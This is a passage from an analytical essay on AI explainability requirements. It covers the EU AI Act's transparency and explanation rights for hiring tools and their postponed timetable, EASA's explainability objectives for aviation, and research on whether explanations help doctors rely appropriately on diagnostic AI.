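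An employer can't write the second reply without the vendor's help, and Article 13 may not require the vendor to give it. Article 13 ties the degree of transparency to the duties of providers and deployers in Section 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A vendor could therefore argue that its tool only has to be transparent enough for the employer to use it properly, even if the employer can't explain a rejection. The safest course for the employer is to require the vendor's help in the purchase contract, for example by specifying that the tool must store the three factors that lowered each applicant's score the most.

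### How standards are meant to make this testable

The phrase "sufficiently transparent" is too general for a provider to test its tool against. EU product law usually sets general requirements and leaves the details to technical standards, which the Commission asks the European standards organisations to write. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A provider may use its own tests instead, but must then be able to convince the authorities that they are good enough.

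Standards are especially important for hiring tools because no outside body checks these tools before sale. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones may currently need an independent assessor. The vendor of the ranking tool decides for itself whether the tool is transparent enough, and an authority might not examine it until someone complains.

A standard for transparency could list what the instructions must contain, or it could test what people can do after reading them. Such a test might require 18 of 20 recruiters to explain what a score of 41 means and name two kinds of application that the tool tends to misjudge. Checking the contents is cheaper, since an auditor can do it in an hour, but a vendor could pass with a manual that no recruiter understands. The UN's rules for the truck's warning signal have a similar weakness.

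The European standards are late. The European Union gave their delay as one reason for amending the Act in July 2026, when many were still in development, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment also added to the work by requiring the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and product safety laws together, so that a medical device maker, for instance, can comply with both at once.

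ISO has made more progress on explainability. Its technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, could help the vendor choose different explanations for recruiters and applicants. But an ISO document doesn't create a presumption of compliance with EU law unless the European standards organisations adopt it and the Commission publishes a reference to it.

The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* matches engineering practices to parts of Article 13, including explainability techniques to the items on explaining and interpreting outputs. A vendor can use it to see where SHAP might be relevant, but it doesn't specify how accurate or understandable the resulting explanations have to be.

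The Commission's guidance has so far dealt mainly with other questions. Its guidelines on classification were due by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish a draft until May and had not finalised it by the end of July. As datalawgy points out in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the draft covers whether a system is high-risk, not how to comply. Even the final version won't be binding, though Jones Day expects authorities to use it as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

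In July the Commission also adopted final guidelines on "transparency", but these concern Article 50, which requires that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. They don't help with Article 13. The Commission planned to develop guidance on the high-risk requirements during 2026, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act*. The amended Act requires guidelines on Articles 13 and 14 but sets no date for them.

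### The new timetable

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Legislators separated the AI amendments from the rest of the Digital Omnibus package to postpone the rules in time, and the amendments took effect on 27 July.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, except for provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, such as hiring tools |
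| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The delay is 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for systems in products. The Commission had proposed starting the rules once standards and other support were available, and no later than these dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, this gives businesses more certainty, but the deadlines will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

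### Does Article 86 already apply?

Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 14 and 26. *Article 113*, which sets the dates, doesn't list Article 86 among its exceptions, so the general date applies. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, in an online edition of the Act, gives the same date.

But Article 86 covers only decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". Article 6(2) classifies those systems as high-risk, and it is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so it doesn't apply until December 2027. The employer could plausibly argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk yet. The applicant could answer, also plausibly, that Annex III already lists such tools and that legislators who wanted to postpone Article 86 would have done so explicitly.

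The employer has a better argument in Article 111(2). For high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III rules apply, the Act binds "operators", who include deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Every hiring tool in use today was on the market before December 2027, so the employer has no duty under Article 86 to explain its use of one. The applicant could object that the recital on this grace period mostly concerns selling and certifying systems, which has little to do with explaining a rejection. But the article itself refers to the whole Regulation.

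Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but it probably gives the applicant nothing she can enforce before December 2027. Article 26 also doesn't yet require the employer to tell her that it used the tool. Until then, her best option is the GDPR.

### Was the delay justified?

Legislators justify the delay by arguing that vendors would otherwise have had to comply with rules nobody could yet interpret with confidence. Standards, guidance and the national authorities that enforce the Act were all late. Each vendor would have had to invent its own test for "sufficiently transparent", and might have had to redo the work once a standard appeared. Authorities in different countries could have reached different conclusions about the same tool. Large companies can cover the cost of such mistakes more easily than small ones.

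This is a reasonable argument for postponing Article 13, although the late material included the Commission's own guidelines. It also depends on vendors using the extra time well. White & Case observe that the delay doesn't materially reduce the work companies have to do.

The delay mainly harms applicants, who go without these protections for another 16 months, and some could wait much longer. If the vendor puts its tool on the market in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, private employers can keep using it under the grace period, which has no end date for them. The vendor can also sell more copies of the same model. Two people rejected in 2029 could therefore have different rights because one employer bought an older tool. Vendors also have a reason to launch products just before the deadline and avoid redesigning them afterwards, even if a redesign would make the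 products easier to understand.

Hiring software changes often, so many tools may lose this protection quickly. But it is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change to its design.

The delay also seems broader than its reasons justify. An employer can tell applicants that it uses a ranking tool, or that nobody read applications below 40th place, without waiting for a European standard. It needs the vendor's help only to explain what lowered a particular score. Legislators could have let the duty to notify applicants start in 2026 and postponed only the requirements that depend on technical tests.

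## Aviation: separate explanations for certifiers and for crews

The AI Act mostly leaves aircraft to aviation law, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has divided explainability into much smaller parts than the Act does. Its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, lists 19 numbered explainability objectives. The first nine (EXP-01 to EXP-09) concern the people who develop, certify or investigate a system. The other ten concern the people who use it during operation, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

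### The current version and its legal status

The current edition, Issue 02 from March 2024, is guidance rather than law. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives in anticipation of later rules, addressed to "applicants", the companies that seek approval for a system. The agency can still use such guidance when deciding on a particular product. EASA wrote in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for one product.

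In June 2026, EASA opened Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, as well as systems that work with little or no human involvement. EASA still lists it as "proposed" on its document page.

The agency is also drafting formal rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications that respond to the section of the AI Act containing Articles 13 and 14. The consultation lasted three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

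A second proposal will connect these general specifications to existing aviation rules, as the agency explains in *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade press article. A status paper that EASA (2026) presented in September lists only the first. EASA's terms of reference for the rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as their basis, so the objectives in Issue 02 are a good guide to what companies may eventually have to do.

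How much a system has to explain to its end users depends on how much it does by itself. The table summarises the levels in Issue 02.

| Level | Example | What the end user needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | A display that makes nearby traffic easier to see | Nothing beyond existing design rules |
| 1B | An assistant that suggests a route | Enough to make the decision |
| 2A | A system that configures the aircraft for landing | Feedback on what it decides and does |
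| 2B | A virtual co-pilot | Reasons the pilot can discuss with it |
| 3A | Drones that one person on the ground manages | Enough to override them when necessary |
| 3B | A fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no end user |

Developers, certifiers and investigators need explanations at every level. If a fully autonomous aircraft crashes, someone still has to find out why.

### Explanations for certifiers and investigators

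A hypothetical tool for air traffic controllers illustrates the objectives. Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. At 14:00 the tool predicts that flights A and B, both at 35,000 feet, will pass 3 miles apart at 14:08. It proposes that A turn ten degrees to the right, which would leave 8 miles between them. The controller can accept or reject the proposal, so the tool is at Level 1B.

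Under the first three objectives, the supplier should list everyone other than end users who needs explanations, work out what each group needs, and document the methods that will provide it. EASA wants these explanations, whether global or local, to help people find remaining bias and check that the system does nothing unintended. For example, a tool trained on controllers' past decisions might propose turning one airline's aircraft more often because of a quirk in the records. A certifier can discover this from how proposals vary across thousands of situations, which a controller looking at one sensible proposal can't see.

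The next five objectives concern monitoring. The tool should be able to indicate its confidence in its output. It should also check whether its inputs are within its operational design domain, the conditions for which the supplier guarantees its performance. This check covers the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. For example, eighteen aircraft in the controller's airspace and a thunderstorm may each be normal, but the training data may contain hardly any cases of both at once.

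EXP-09 requires a way to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. Accident investigators should be able to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and see when communication between the system and the user got worse. EASA notes that this may mean recording voices or taking images of the user's workstation. Systems on board an aircraft need a memory that survives a crash.

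The client, an airline or air traffic service, can also use these records to monitor whether its staff are using the system safely, while the supplier looks for inputs that have drifted from those it expected. Pilots have the same reason to worry about this monitoring as the truck drivers whose employer could see whether they responded to a warning. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says in Halldale's article that nobody should use pilots' operational data to punish them.

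### Explanations for pilots and controllers

EASA considers an explanation relevant if the recipient can use it to judge whether the system's decision is appropriate (EXP-12). This is a good standard because a supplier can test it by including some bad proposals. EASA suggests that explanations might cover the system's goal, the context of its training, its usual reasoning, the circumstances it considered, the trade-offs it made and its data sources.

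Flight B is the most important circumstance for the controller, since A wouldn't have to turn if B weren't there. The trade-offs matter too. If the air traffic service, as the client, has set the tool to save fuel, a controller who doesn't know this may mistake a fuel-saving route for an error. EASA suggests that users could learn about such settings before they start work.

The right level of detail depends on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their general trust in the system (EXP-13). An urgent situation calls for a short explanation. EASA also observes that people may accept less detail from a system they trust and want more from one they don't. Suppliers shouldn't set the level of detail on this basis, because a controller who trusted the tool too much would then see the least.

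The supplier should define when each explanation appears (EXP-15) and let users ask for more (EXP-16). For example, if a system can lower an aircraft's undercarriage, the crew should know before it does so, because the change affects how the aircraft performs and could startle them.

**Validity.** Under EXP-17, the supplier should ensure that explanations are valid. EASA devotes more than a page to timing but doesn't suggest how to ensure validity. This is the most serious gap in the objectives, because a short, clear explanation that appears at the right moment can still point to the wrong aircraft.

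**Warnings.** Users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to act (EXP-19), and their training should cover what to do when monitoring detects a problem (EXP-18). The European Cockpit Association worries that an AI system at the limits of its design domain might stop giving answers, or make one up without telling the user.

### Writing the objectives as requirements

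Many of the objectives are for the supplier to "define" or "characterise" something, so they identify the decisions a requirement has to contain but leave the answers open. That is reasonable because the guidance covers uses as different as cockpits and runway inspection. The table gives possible answers for the route tool, with invented figures.

| Objective | Requirement | Acceptance criterion |
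|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour, for certifiers (EXP-02 and 03) | The supplier shall report which details of a flight affect the proposals | Changing a detail that the report calls irrelevant, such as the airline's name, changes no proposal in 10,000 recorded situations |
| Recording, for investigators (EXP-09) | The tool shall record its inputs, proposals and explanations and the controller's responses, with times | Investigators who have only the record can put all events in order in 20 of 20 staged incidents |
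| Content (EXP-12) | An explanation shall show the aircraft that make the change necessary, and the closest distance with and without it | Controllers reject at least 27 of 30 proposals that would cause a new conflict and accept at least 81 of 90 sound ones |
| Level of detail (EXP-13) | The first view shall show only these aircraft, their tracks and the two distances | After looking for three seconds, 18 of 20 controllers can say which aircraft are in conflict |
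| Timing (EXP-15) | The explanation shall appear with the proposal if the conflict is at least two minutes away, and otherwise only in a later replay | The tool does this in all of 500 simulated conflicts, half of them less than two minutes away |
| Validity (EXP-17) | The aircraft shown shall be the ones that caused the proposal | In 500 recorded situations, removing these aircraft ends the proposal, and removing all the others leaves it unchanged |
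| Warning (EXP-19) | When conditions leave the design domain, the tool shall warn the controller within two radar updates and name the condition | The tool warns in all of 100 simulations outside the domain and in at most 2 of 100 inside it |

Experienced controllers could pass the content test even if the explanation were useless, because they may recognise a bad proposal from the radar picture alone. The supplier should give a second group the same proposals without explanations and check that the group that saw explanations does better.

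Some of these tests need a realistic simulator. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a virtual copy of the upper airspace over England that can replay past traffic. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence needed to show that this copy is accurate enough in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin*, but they don't yet claim that it is. The copy's radar data arrive every six seconds, so the tool would have 12 seconds to warn the controller if it were allowed two updates.

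### What research says controllers need

EASA's separation of developers from end users has support in the literature. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, reviewed 236 articles for the German Aerospace Center and analysed 48 of them. They found two main groups of users. Developers need to know how the model works internally, while end users need to understand its results and behaviour. Controllers are end users who know their field very well, so they want reasons given in air traffic control terms.

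The review also gives suppliers reasons for caution. EASA wants explanations to include the system's confidence where necessary. Theis and colleagues found that error margins make people more willing to accept a result, but also that most people struggle with uncertain information. They cite research in which information about causes made people with experience in a field less confident and less accurate. If this is true of controllers, a correct explanation could make their decisions worse. But the review's search terms didn't mention aviation, and much of its advice for controllers comes from other fields.

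In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two Project Bluebird programs direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and highlights any aircraft that could come too close to the one it is directing. Falcon calculates the best plans for all the aircraft together and displays these plans as well.

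The highlights helped controllers find mistakes, such as Hawk treating one aircraft as a risk to another because it was catching up at 12 knots, which the controllers called "basically nothing". At that closing speed, an aircraft 10 nautical miles behind would take 25 minutes to come within 5. Falcon's plans gave controllers more information, but one controller said there was "a lot to interpret". This supports showing a short view first and the full plan on request.

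Understanding the programs didn't always make controllers trust them. The controllers could see that Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation, but they couldn't understand why. They grew more negative as a program repeated its mistakes. If their criticisms were right, the displays were working properly when they lowered trust.

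These findings are preliminary, and the controllers were watching, not handling live traffic. Neither Hawk nor Falcon is a machine-learning model, so controllers can evidently find a program hard to interpret even when developers wrote its rules or optimisation method.

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, chose a more technical explanation. They trained a neural network to steer one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. At each step, the network scores turning left, turning right and continuing straight. A bar chart shows how sensitive the best score is to small changes in each input, such as the aircraft's position or heading.

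The chart could help a developer debug the network, but a controller would learn little from a tall bar for the zone's coordinates, which doesn't show how close the aircraft would come to the zone or why left is better than right. The chart may not even reliably show how the network uses those coordinates, because the zone was always in the middle of the grid and training gave the network no examples of how a different position should affect its choice. Mehmeti and colleagues didn't test the chart with controllers.

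Research on nuclear sites suggests that certifiers need local explanations too. *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* (Taylor, Jay and colleagues, 2022) presented scenarios to 16 stakeholders, asked what they would want to know, and compared their answers with how people explain things. Sixteen people are too few to show how common each need is.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) builds on that study with a design for a robot that inspects drums of nuclear waste. An operator may ask why the robot went to one place instead of another, and it could answer that its sensors had detected an obstacle. A safety inspector may instead ask why the robot can't go to a place that is too close to a drum. The robot would try the instruction internally, without moving, and report which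 rule prevented it.

A certifier could similarly ask why the route tool rejects a left turn for flight A. If the explanation is that A would pass 4 miles from flight C, the certifier learns that the tool applies the 5-mile rule in that case. But the robot's main decisions follow explicit plans that engineers can check exhaustively. If the route tool is a learned model, rejecting 500 unsafe turns doesn't prove that it will reject the next one.

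### When there are only seconds to act

One objection is that a crew with seconds to act can't use an explanation. EASA agrees that a real-time explanation has no benefit in a time-critical situation. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest giving less detail in an emergency, so that people don't lose time they could use to avert the danger. The objection applies less to tools that look further ahead. In the example, the controller has eight minutes before A and B pass each other.

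For urgent cases, EASA proposes giving the explanation at another time. Learning in training how a system works helps users interpret its actions later, which EASA calls "latent explainability". Users can also get an explanation afterwards. For example, *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a timeline that lets controllers and instructors replay each conflict and see which strategy the program chose and how it changed its plan.

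Theis and colleagues recommend informing users at times when there are no conflicts and the workload is low, though they cite only one source. The advice suits training and review, but an explanation delayed until then comes too late to help a controller judge an urgent proposal.

With latent explainability, users have to work out the explanation for themselves and may get it wrong. A controller might think the tool turned an aircraft to avoid traffic when it was actually avoiding a storm. Updates can make this worse by changing the tool's behaviour after the controller's training. The proposed rules would help a little, because EASA says in Halldale's article that the rules don't allow systems to keep learning during operation. Suppliers would therefore have to introduce changes through a controlled process.

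Suppliers could test the training by asking controllers who have completed it to predict what the tool will propose in 50 traffic situations, and repeating the exercise after every major update. If these controllers predict no better than untrained ones, the training hasn't given them the understanding that is supposed to replace an explanation.

Pilots might still object that someone who follows a system without time to judge its advice isn't really making the decision. The European Cockpit Association wants human operators to remain the only decision-makers. A pilot can decide in advance when to follow a system, but only if there is good evidence of when it is reliable. In an emergency, the crew therefore depends on the explanations and test results that certifiers examined before the system entered service.

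## Medical diagnosis: whether explanations lead doctors to trust correctly

Doctors usually have more time to think than a flight crew in an emergency, so they are more likely to be able to consider an explanation before they have to act. Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations help doctors notice a system's mistakes, with mostly disappointing results. Explanations often make people trust a system more, which is easy to mistake for helping them judge when to trust it.

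### What the hospital, the doctor and the patient need

A hospital that buys a tool to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays needs evidence that it works on the hospital's own patients, who may be older or sicker than the people in the training data. Many hospitals don't collect this evidence. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 61 per cent of hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44 per cent had checked for bias.

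A doctor needs grounds to accept or overrule a particular result. In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues asked clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine what those grounds would be. The clinicians wanted to see which facts about the patient had led to a prediction, so that they could compare these with their own judgement and justify their decision to others. They also wanted to know when the model tends to fail. In *"Hello AI"* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues report similar answers from 21 pathologists, who wanted to know the sort of things about the model that they would know about a human colleague, such as its strengths and whether it tends to be cautious.

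Patients seldom see the tool's output. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked about 1,000 Danish adults to choose between hypothetical systems. Respondents cared most that a doctor stayed responsible for the decision, then that the system was explainable, and then that it had been tested for discrimination. Patients are therefore relying on doctors to catch the tool's mistakes, which doctors may not be able to do.

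### Counting appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The table below uses invented numbers to show why a rise in trust doesn't prove that reliance is appropriate. Doctors judge 100 X-rays with the pneumonia tool, which gives the correct answer for 80 of them. The answer is always yes or no, so a doctor who overrules a wrong answer is right.

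| | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Right results followed, of 80 | 70 | 74 | 76 |
| Wrong results overruled, of 20 | 14 | 6 | 17 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 84 | 80 | 93 |

The reassuring explanation raises the doctors' trust by more than a point, but they make four more mistakes and do no better than the tool would alone. The useful explanation hardly changes their overall trust, because it makes them more willing to follow some results and less willing to follow others. A hospital that relied only on a questionnaire about trust would therefore wrongly choose the reassuring explanation.

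These counts don't show whether a doctor who agrees with a wrong result would have made the same mistake alone. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues address this by asking people for an answer before and after they see the advice. They then calculate how often people who start out wrong switch when the advice is correct, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

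Pathologists who agree with a wrong AI prediction may have made the same diagnosis harder to judge as over-reliance, because they may also have been wrong without the AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without AI assistance. The AI displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of the 5,264 assisted diagnoses, a count inferred from the reported numbers. The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those 120 cases (77.5 per cent), a rate that would suggest severe over-reliance if taken alone. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so only 12 went from right to wrong.

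At most 39 of the 120 diagnoses can have been right without assistance, and 12 of those became wrong with it, which is at least 31 per cent. Some of these changes may be chance, since pathologists don't always agree with their own earlier readings. The assistance was still clearly worthwhile overall, because 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right.

### The experiment with biased models

The best-known medical test of explanations is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published in JAMA in December 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Each participant saw up to nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease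 was the cause.

The clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, as a baseline. In the next six, they also saw an AI model's judgement, which came from a standard model in three cases and a deliberately biased one in the other three. One biased version, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see explanations as well. These were heatmaps, a form of feature attribution that colours the parts of the image that most affected the result.

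| What the clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

Heatmaps reduced the damage from the biased models by 2.3 points before rounding, a difference that was not statistically significant. The heatmaps could have revealed the bias, because for a biased model they highlighted areas irrelevant to the disease, such as bone, whose density changes with age. An expert in machine learning might have recognised this at once, but most of the clinicians did not, and two thirds of them hadn't known that AI models could be biased in this way.

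These heatmaps were therefore not explanations for this audience under Bohlender and Köhl's definition, even though they were faithful to the model. A hospital can also use the figures to estimate when such a tool does more harm than good. Without heatmaps, the gain from good advice cancels the loss from biased advice when about 20 per cent of results are biased (2.9 / 14.2). With heatmaps, the break-even point is about 33 per cent (4.4 / 13.5), though both figures are very uncertain.

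The experiment has limits. The clinicians were answering a survey, so they risked nothing, and half of the AI's judgements came from biased models, which would be very unusual in a working hospital. It also tested only heatmaps. *An Exploratory Study*, which tested language models on urology images, cites the result and recommends other protections, including testing the tool on the intended patients, reporting results separately for subgroups and monitoring the tool once it is in use.

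### What later trials found

Research since then has mostly found that the AI's prediction improves doctors' accuracy and that the explanation adds little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without the AI, 87.7 per cent with its prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not significant.

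*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reported a similar result for ten sonographers who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The model's predictions reduced their errors considerably, but adding explanations brought no significant further improvement. The effect of explanations varied widely between sonographers, and some did worse with them than without. A hospital that tests a tool on only a few enthusiastic doctors could therefore get a misleading result.

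In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts relied on AI more under time pressure, and those with more experience relied on it less. They abandoned a correct judgement because of faulty AI advice about 7 per cent of the time. A trial with senior staff who are not under time pressure will probably underestimate how often less experienced staff follow faulty advice on a busy night shift.

Newer systems can give written reasoning instead of a heatmap. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a reasoning model with an agentic system, which also uses tools and shows the doctor what it did with them. Doctors distrusted 52.9 per cent of the reasoning model's correct outputs but only 4.6 per cent of the agentic system's. They trusted wrong outputs at similar rates, 27.4 and 23.9 per cent respectively. Showing the work therefore made doctors much more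 willing to accept correct answers but only slightly better at spotting wrong ones. These figures are based on the trust doctors expressed, so they don't show what the doctors would have done with a patient.

Some studies are more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one of these, researchers mixed correct and incorrect recommendations, and explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the others. But three of the 11 also reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or people were short of time.

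### Why explanations fail to expose mistakes

Experiments outside medicine, where participants are easier to recruit, give a better idea of the reasons. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw exactly how the model calculated a price from two or eight features, while others saw only its output. People who saw the two-feature calculation were better at predicting the model's estimates, but they did not follow the model more sensibly. People who saw how the model calculated prices were also worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because the extra figures distracted them from what was unusual about the apartment.

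Some tests of understanding, including the trials suggested earlier for truck approval and air traffic control, ask people to predict a system's output. A person can pass such a test and still not notice when the output is wrong. If a requirement depends on people catching mistakes, the test must include wrong outputs and measure whether people notice them.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, including judging the tone of reviews and answering law school admission questions. People did better with the AI's help than alone, but explanations didn't increase the benefit. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the medical version of this the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads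 clinicians to trust bad advice.

One cause is that people don't read explanations closely. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make them do so in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These obstacles reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a supplier that relies on satisfaction surveys could end up removing them.

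*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) suggests that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In experiments with mazes of varying difficulty, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze from scratch. A line through the maze is such an explanation, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall.

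A heatmap over a lung shows which areas influenced the model's output, but the doctor still has to decide what is there, which was the original task. An explanation such as "the report from 3 March describes fluid in the left lung" would be easier to check, since the doctor can open the report. Such explanations seem the most promising for medicine, though they work better for tools that use written records than for tools that analyze images.

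### Stated trust and measured reliance

Much of the evidence in favour of explanations comes from what people say about them. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. This partly supports the explainability-trust hypothesis and is encouraging for suppliers that want doctors to adopt their products.

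Meta-analyses of performance are less favourable. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined experiments and found no significant benefit from adding explanations to an AI's predictions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no significant difference to this. These results resemble the middle column of the invented table more than the right-hand one.

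The evidence on clinicians' trust is mixed, like the general evidence that Kästner and colleagues reviewed. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues that reached this conclusion. It also cites a study by Wysocki and colleagues, who found that explanations helped with ambiguous cases and supported less experienced staff, but required extra effort and created a risk that people would use them to confirm what they already believed.

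How researchers ask about trust also affects what they find. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* showed medical experts an example heatmap and asked whether explainability would "build your confidence". As with the navigation apps, respondents risk nothing by saying yes. Other studies leave out the most important cases, those where the AI's advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave participants only correct advice, as the paper acknowledges, so anyone who trusted the advice more automatically did better. Such a study can show whether explanations reduce unjustified distrust, but it can't detect over-reliance.

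Unjustified distrust is also a problem. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* notes that trust falls quickly after a system makes an error and often doesn't fully recover. It adds that doctors and patients tolerate errors from AI less than errors from doctors. If a good tool makes one memorable mistake in its first week, doctors may ignore it for months, and patients will suffer from mistakes it would have prevented.

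### Is accuracy enough?

Some people argue that hospitals should ask for proof that machine-learning tools work instead of asking for explanations. The philosopher Alex John London argues this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies people's moods. In London's view, doctors were right to use both because they demonstrably helped patients. Medical theories have often been plausible but wrong, so a plausible explanation of how a treatment works is weaker evidence than a careful test.

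Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) apply this to explanation tools in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They recommend thorough validation, inside and outside the organisation that built the model, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, doctors should rely on extrinsic trust.

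The public may agree, judging by two citizens' juries in England described in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021). In medical scenarios, the jurors preferred a more accurate system to a more explainable one, but for hiring and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. This distinction is sensible, because a patient mainly wants to get better, while a rejected applicant wants to know whether the decision was fair.

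One good reply to London is that the comparison with drugs sets a high standard. Regulators approve drugs after trials that measure what happens to patients, whereas developers often test AI tools only on old records. Another is that an average can hide a failure. A tool that is right 90 per cent of the time overall might be right only 60 per cent of the time for patients over 80, and a doctor treating one of those patients needs to know that. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that a heatmap won't show her this, but a sentence reporting the tool's accuracy for her patient's age group might. That sentence comes from validation, and it is also a global explanation of the tool's limits.

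Another reply is that the doctor may know facts that the tool wasn't given. Suppose the tool puts the chance of pneumonia at 60 per cent and the patient mentions three days of fever. The doctor should raise the estimate only if the tool hasn't already taken the fever into account. So however accurate the tool is, she can't combine what she knows with its estimate unless she knows its inputs.

London's argument therefore works better against heatmaps and similar displays than against explanation in general. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly argues that most explanation methods make a system seem more interpretable than it is, and that doctors should instead learn the system's intended use, its limits, its uncertainty and the evidence for it.

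### When the system is much better than the doctor

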